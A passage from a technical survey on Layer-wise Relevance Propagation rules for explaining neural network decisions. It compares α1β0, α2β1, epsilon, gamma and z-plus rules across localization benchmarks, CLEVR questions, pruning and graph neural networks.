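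On this account, random weights in the upper layers do not harm the heatmap because they align as well as trained ones. In tests on VGG-16 with ImageNet images, Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient with one of these rules in more and more layers, starting from the top, and the alignment rose steadily. It was higher in a network with random weights than in a trained one, whose weight vectors are less orthogonal and differ more in length. The random network's heatmaps resembled the whole photograph, while the trained network's heatmaps kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it.

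The theory fits guided backpropagation better than it fits the z-plus rule. The z-plus rule has a separate normalization for each neuron, but Zheng and colleagues bring it into their framework by treating the normalization as a single constant, which disappears when software rescales the heatmap. Written as a modified gradient, the rule multiplies the signal at a neuron k without bias by 1 − c_k, where c_k is the neuron's cancellation ratio. Their account is therefore exact only if all the neurons in a layer have the same ratio.

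Zheng and colleagues also tested the rank-one explanation by deleting most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them. They kept 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and one row and one column of each convolutional filter. The heatmaps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they take to predict no change. But deletion on this scale probably creates neurons with few or no shared inputs, which the theorem excludes, and it limits which positions can receive relevance. The result is therefore compatible with both accounts. Zheng and colleagues have stronger evidence against the argument from large activations. When they propagated only the weakest 10% of the non-zero activations from an upper layer, the heatmap looked much the same as with the strongest 10%.

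Both theories may be right about different things. The rank-one theorem explains why the class drops out of an α1β0 heatmap, and alignment suggests why the remaining pattern looks like the photograph. A heatmap with clear outlines of the object is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about that object, since a network with random weights can produce one too.

Zheng and colleagues interpret these heatmaps more favourably, as showing the input information that the network used in its decision rather than importance scores. The lost leaves and branches support part of this, since they show that a trained network's upper layers discard the background. But information that reaches the upper layers may be evidence for a class, evidence against it, or irrelevant to it, and all three look the same in an α1β0 heatmap. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this information is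 enough for the decision by feeding heatmaps back into a classifier, but they used heatmaps from guided backpropagation, so the results don't show whether the same is true for LRP.

Alignment may also explain why such heatmaps do well when researchers remove the most relevant pixels. According to Zheng and colleagues, those pixels feed many active neurons, so removing them disrupts the decision. Removing them would probably disturb the scores of other classes too, but a test that follows only the predicted class cannot detect this.

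## Tests that compare the rules

If α1β0 explanations are not specific to the class, the rule should do badly in tests that depend on the class and may do well in others. Comparisons on photographs, rendered scenes and graphs roughly fit this expectation. The tests also differ in network and measure, which could also explain why the best rule varies between them. Most of the direct comparisons between α1β0 and α2β1 date from before 2025.

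### CaffeNet and GoogLeNet

Montavon and colleagues remarked in 2017 that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet and α1β0 was more stable on GoogLeNet, but they gave no numbers. CaffeNet has eight layers with weights and GoogLeNet has 22, so depth is a likely explanation for the difference.

Under α2β1, a layer can multiply the total absolute relevance by up to 3, so the total can grow by a factor of up to 6,561 over eight layers and about 31 billion over 22. Under α1β0, the factor is 1 at any depth.

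However, real heatmaps stay far below these bounds, and a large bound does not by itself make a heatmap bad. VGG-16 has a bound of 43 million under α2β1, yet α2β1 located objects better than α1β0 on that network in a later test. α2β1 also doubles relevance at neurons without negative inputs, and this uncorrected error could grow with depth. Relevance that passes through five such neurons ends up 32 times too large.

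Measuring the total relevance at each layer of both networks would help to separate these explanations, but Montavon and colleagues do not report these measurements. They define continuity as the largest change in the heatmap per unit of change in the image, but they use this measure to compare deep Taylor LRP with gradient-based methods, not with α2β1. The norms are therefore a plausible explanation, but the observation cannot confirm it.

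### Locating objects in photographs

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) compared α1β0 and α2β1 quantitatively in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. They tested each rule first in every layer, then only in the convolutional layers, with the basic rule or a very small ε in the fully connected layers. They call the second arrangement a composite. Some versions also use the flat rule in the layer next to the pixels.

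Their measure is the fraction μ of a heatmap's positive relevance that falls inside the box around the object. Because μ tends to be higher for large objects, they also report μ_w, which is μ times the image's area divided by the box's area. If a box covers a tenth of the image and holds 30% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.3 and μ_w is 3. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over the image has a μ_w of 1.

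The tests ran CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, where one image often shows several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labelled with one class. The heatmaps always explained the correct class, even when the network had predicted a different one.

| Rules | μ_w, CaffeNet | μ, CaffeNet | μ_w, VGG-16 | μ, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
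| α1β0 in every layer | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| α2β1 in every layer | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite with α2β1 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite with α1β0, flat first layer | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite with α2β1, flat first layer | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
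| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

For VGG-16, the published table has two rows labelled as α2β1 in every layer and none for the plain composite with α2β1. The one with a μ_w of 1.797 is probably the missing composite, because the table is sorted by μ_w and that row sits among the other composites.

When one rule covered the whole network, α2β1 scored higher than α1β0 on both networks and both measures. When the rules covered only the convolutional layers, α2β1 still scored higher on VGG-16, with or without a flat first layer. On CaffeNet, α1β0 scored higher without the flat first layer. With the flat layer, α2β1 scored higher on μ_w and slightly lower on μ, so the better rule depended on how much weight small objects received.

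Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that the composite arrangement matters more than the choice of α. Their CaffeNet results support this. Moving α1β0 out of the fully connected layers raised μ_w by 1.18, while replacing it with α2β1 everywhere raised it by 0.36. But on VGG-16, each change raised μ_w by about 0.09. The plain composites on VGG-16 also did slightly worse on the unweighted μ than the same rules used everywhere.

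The datasets probably account for much of this difference. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observe that the alpha-beta rule tends to mark every object in the picture, which hurts its results on Pascal VOC much more than on ImageNet. The basic rule moved in the opposite direction, beating both uniform alpha-beta settings on CaffeNet but ranking last among the tested methods on VGG-16. They attribute this to VGG-16's greater depth and the resulting shattered gradients. The network, the dataset and the software all changed together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

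The measure is based on the assumption that a good heatmap lies on the object, which is true only if the network bases its decision on the object. To check this, the researchers painted over either the object's box or everything outside it with average colours. Covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption for the average image, but some predictions may still rest on the background.

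μ also ignores negative relevance. A heatmap can put any amount of it on the wrong animal, or on the right one, without changing the score. This may favour α2β1, which uses negative relevance to cancel positive relevance at pixels with mixed effects.

### Questions about rendered scenes

*Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020) avoids the doubt about backgrounds by using artificial images. Its test is based on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids on a grey surface, each paired with questions. The test uses 10,000 new scenes with 3 to 10 objects and 39,761 questions that each concern a single object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The rendering software records which pixels belong to the sphere, which gives an exact mask of where the relevance should be.

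The network was a Relation Network, in which four convolutional layers process the image and a separate part turns the question into a vector. It then joins this vector to every pair of positions in the final feature map, runs each pair through four fully connected layers, adds up the results, and passes the sum through three more such layers to choose among 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the test questions correctly, so it must usually have found the right object.

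The test used two scores for heatmaps. Mass accuracy is the fraction of all relevance that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. On these scores, α1β0 in every layer beat both the epsilon rule in every layer and a composite of the two rules. The published scores cover only α1β0 in every layer, so the size of its lead is unknown.

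This is the opposite of the CaffeNet result, where α1β0 in every layer was the worst LRP setting. It is also surprising because the network has seven fully connected layers. Montavon and colleagues advise using few such layers because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in them, and rank-one convergence should be fast there.

A likely explanation, which Osman and colleagues did not test, is that the question changes the Relation Network's activations. An ordinary classifier runs the same forward pass whichever class a user wants explained, so its explanations for zebra and elephant can differ only because of the backward pass. In the Relation Network, if pairs of positions that contain the cyan sphere activate strongly for a question about it, a rule that follows strong activations will lead back to the sphere even when its result no longer depends on which answer is being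 explained. The four layers that process each pair cannot move relevance from one pair to another.

The test therefore shows that α1β0 can find the object a question is about. It does not show that the heatmap would change if a user asked why the network had answered "metal" instead of "rubber", because the heatmaps explain only the predicted answer. The later defence of α1β0 that relied on question answering has the same limit.

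An expanded version of the study compares ten explanation methods, and its researchers state that they chose the best variant of each on the benchmark itself. Because the benchmark has so many questions and the study tested so few LRP variants, chance is unlikely to have determined which rule scored best. But a user with a different network has no masks for repeating the selection.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller while keeping its accuracy. To choose which filters to remove, a program can run LRP on a set of reference images, add up the relevance that each filter receives, and delete the filters with the least. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom et al., 2019) used this method with α1β0 in every layer.

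Samek, Arras and colleagues cite the result as a case where α1β0 worked very well, in contrast to its "somewhat too low selectivity" in ordinary image classification. *Pruning by Explaining* did not compare α1β0 with other LRP variants and leaves that comparison to future work, so α1β0 may be the best choice for pruning or merely a good enough one. The paper uses α1β0 because the rule identifies the pathways that contribute positively to the selected outputs, resists shattered gradients and has a basis in deep Taylor decomposition.

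Another reason to expect α1β0 to suit pruning is that its explanations of positive logits contain no negative relevance, so a filter's relevance cannot cancel across classes. Under a signed rule, a filter that supports one class and counts against another might have a relevance of +5 on zebra images and −5 on elephant images. These add up to zero, so the filter would be among the first pruned, although both decisions depend on it. Pruning also does not require knowing which class a filter supports, as long as it supports one.

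Because of the same property, a filter whose only use is to suppress wrong classes may receive little or no relevance under α1β0, and the program may delete it. Comparing α1β0 with a signed rule whose relevance is made positive before summing would show how often this matters.

### Graph networks in 2026

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, compared four rules on the same trained graph neural networks. A graph neural network takes a set of linked nodes as input, and each layer updates a node's value using those of its neighbours. The team wanted to explain cancer classifiers that run on networks of interacting proteins. Nobody knows the right explanations for those classifiers, so the researchers first built small artificial graphs and chose which nodes carried the signal.

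The researchers used four kinds of graph, each with 8 to 12 nodes. The signal was in a single node ("needle"), a central node and its neighbours ("hub"), a connected group of five ("pathway"), or a chain of five with increasing strength ("cascade"). They raised the values of the signal nodes for one class and lowered them for the other. All other nodes held weak random noise. Each network had three graph layers with ReLUs, followed by an average over the nodes and a linear classifier.

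The table gives the fraction of absolute relevance that each rule assigned to the signal nodes.

| Task | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Hub | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Pathway | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Cascade | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On the hub, pathway and cascade tasks, the most relevant node was always a signal node under the epsilon and gamma rules. Under the other two rules, this was true in 60% to 64% of the graphs. Spreading relevance evenly over all nodes would score 0.42 on the pathway and cascade tasks, and the z-plus rule did not score much higher.

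The z-plus rule probably failed largely because the implementation set negative inputs to zero, as well as negative weights. In the hub task, the neighbours of the central node have values near +2 in one class and −2 in the other. Clipping sets the −2 values to zero, while a noise node at +0.3 keeps its value and can receive the relevance. A rule that loses the signal in half the graphs and picks a node at random in those would be right somewhat more than half the time, as observed.

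The alpha-beta rule had a different problem on the hub task. It placed 84% of absolute relevance but only 59% of positive relevance on the signal nodes, which suggests that it often gave those nodes the wrong sign. The paper does not report the values of α and β, so the cause is hard to trace.

The value of γ is missing too. The gamma rule scored slightly higher than the epsilon rule on every task, by 0.01 to 0.06, which could mean that γ was small or that the positive and negative inputs of most neurons did not cancel much. Networks of this depth also have less noise for the gamma rule to remove.

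All four rules did poorly on the needle task, but the network had learned that task less well and classified only 80% of its test graphs correctly. In a separate experiment with a network that solved the needle task perfectly, the epsilon rule put 65% of absolute relevance on the right node. The low scores may therefore be due more to the network than to the rules. Higgins and colleagues then used the epsilon rule for their cancer data.

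For image classifiers, the study mainly gives reason for caution when a layer's inputs can be negative. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so clipping them would change nothing, and the z-plus rule would not have its main disadvantage.

### Image models since 2025

Newer tests on image models mostly vary γ or β over a range, as the 2025 spectral analysis of VGG-16 did. Binder and co-workers found in the same year that a high β worsens pixel-flipping results, which conflicts with their 2016 test that favoured β = 1 over β = 0. This change fits the older remark about GoogLeNet, since one of the newer networks, ResNet-50, is much deeper than CaffeNet.

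This finding and the better reproducibility of averaged α1β0 heatmaps do not contradict the VGG-16 result for object localization, because they concern other networks and different properties. For example, a heatmap can be reproducible and still mark both animals in a photograph. The large gain on the vision transformer ViT-B-16 is evidence for favouring the dominant contributions, but it came from replacing epsilon with gamma, so it does not show whether gamma is better than alpha-beta.

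### Why the winner changes

A rule's score depends partly on whether the test requires it to distinguish between classes. Pascal VOC images can contain objects of several classes, so a rule scores well only if its heatmap for "dog" leaves out a cat in the same image. When each image contains one object, or a question already specifies the object, a rule can ignore the class and still score nearly as well.

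How a test treats the sign of relevance can reverse its ranking of the same two heatmaps. Suppose two heatmaps explain the class "cat" for a photograph of a cat and a dog, and each has a total relevance of 10.

| Heatmap | On the cat | On the dog | On the background | Score counting positive relevance only | Score counting absolute relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
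| Signed | 12 | −4 | +6 and −4 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Each score is the fraction of relevance that falls on the cat. The signed heatmap scores higher if negative relevance is ignored, as in the measure of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, but the one-colour heatmap scores higher if negative relevance counts by its absolute size. Osman and colleagues faced this choice when they reduced three colour channels to one number per pixel, and they tried six methods because the literature had not agreed on one. The signed heatmap also marks the dog as evidence against "cat", which may be what a user wants to know, but this does not raise its score under either measure.

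Pixel-flipping does not need boxes or masks, but its result depends on what replaces the pixels, as Montavon and colleagues point out. In their example on handwritten digits, they set patches of 4 by 4 pixels to black. On a black background, this erases strokes but leaves gaps unchanged, so correctly marking the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 would not improve a heatmap's score.

Choosing rules by such a measure, as Montavon and colleagues also advise, is sensible for a specific task, but the chosen rule's good score is then partly a result of the selection. Testing the rule with another measure, or on images not used to choose it, can provide a fairer check.

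### What a readable heatmap does not show

Kohlbrenner and colleagues took measurements because researchers had adopted the usual way of combining the rules based only on human impressions. They describe α1β0 heatmaps as "visually pleasing" but lacking class specificity.

A viewer who finds a heatmap convincing is comparing it with what a person would look at. Samek, Arras and colleagues recall a competition-winning model that recognized images of horses by a copyright tag. An accurate heatmap for that model would have highlighted a seemingly irrelevant corner of the image, so a viewer judging by readability would have preferred a clean but wrong heatmap of the horse.

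Processing after the backward pass also makes heatmaps easier to read. For their overlays on CLEVR images, Samek, Arras and colleagues took the absolute value of each pixel's relevance and blurred the result over a distance of 2% of the image size. Blurring hides speckle from any rule, and taking absolute values hides the difference between evidence for and against an answer. As a result, heatmaps from two rules can look more alike than the underlying relevance values are.

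An ugly heatmap can also be accurate. Montavon and colleagues trace some ugly patterns to the network itself, for example to noisy filters in the first layer or a first convolution that moves across the image in large steps. They suggest averaging the heatmaps of several slightly shifted copies of the image. This makes the result easier to read but can remove a sign that the network was poorly trained.
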